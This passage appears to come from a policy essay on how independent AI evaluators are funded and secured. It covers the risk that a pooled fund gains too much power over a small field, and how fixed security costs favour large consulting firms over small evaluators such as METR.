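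Whoever runs the fund would also have a lot of power over a small profession. If the fund became evaluators' main source of income, they would have reason to please its managers, and unusual methods might never get funded. Donors and governments should therefore keep funding some work outside it. The fund should probably start small. Spending $150 million at once in a field with a few hundred qualified people would mostly raise their salaries, so much of the early money should go to training.

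### Do security demands favour large firms?

Many security costs depend little on an organisation's size. A 15-person evaluator and a consulting company with hundreds of thousands of staff both need someone in charge of security, a way to detect intruders and regular outside checks. If these cost $500,000 a year, they would take up a sixth of a $3 million budget at the small evaluator, but a tiny share of the consulting company's budget. After its two incidents this spring, METR put more money into security and worked with outside consultants on the investigation. An evaluator without METR's donors might have had to cancel tests to do the same.

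Strict requirements therefore favour large firms, especially when the testing needs the deepest access. This reduces competition. It also threatens impartiality, because large consulting firms are more likely to have other business with AI companies. Lowering the standards would be the wrong remedy, since secrets stolen from a small evaluator can do as much damage as secrets stolen from a large one.

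Developers can reduce the problem by matching their security demands to the access they give and by lending small evaluators a secure place to work. Funders can help by routinely including security costs in their grants. A pooled fund could pay for one secure site that many small evaluators share, so that each developer would not have to inspect every evaluator's office.
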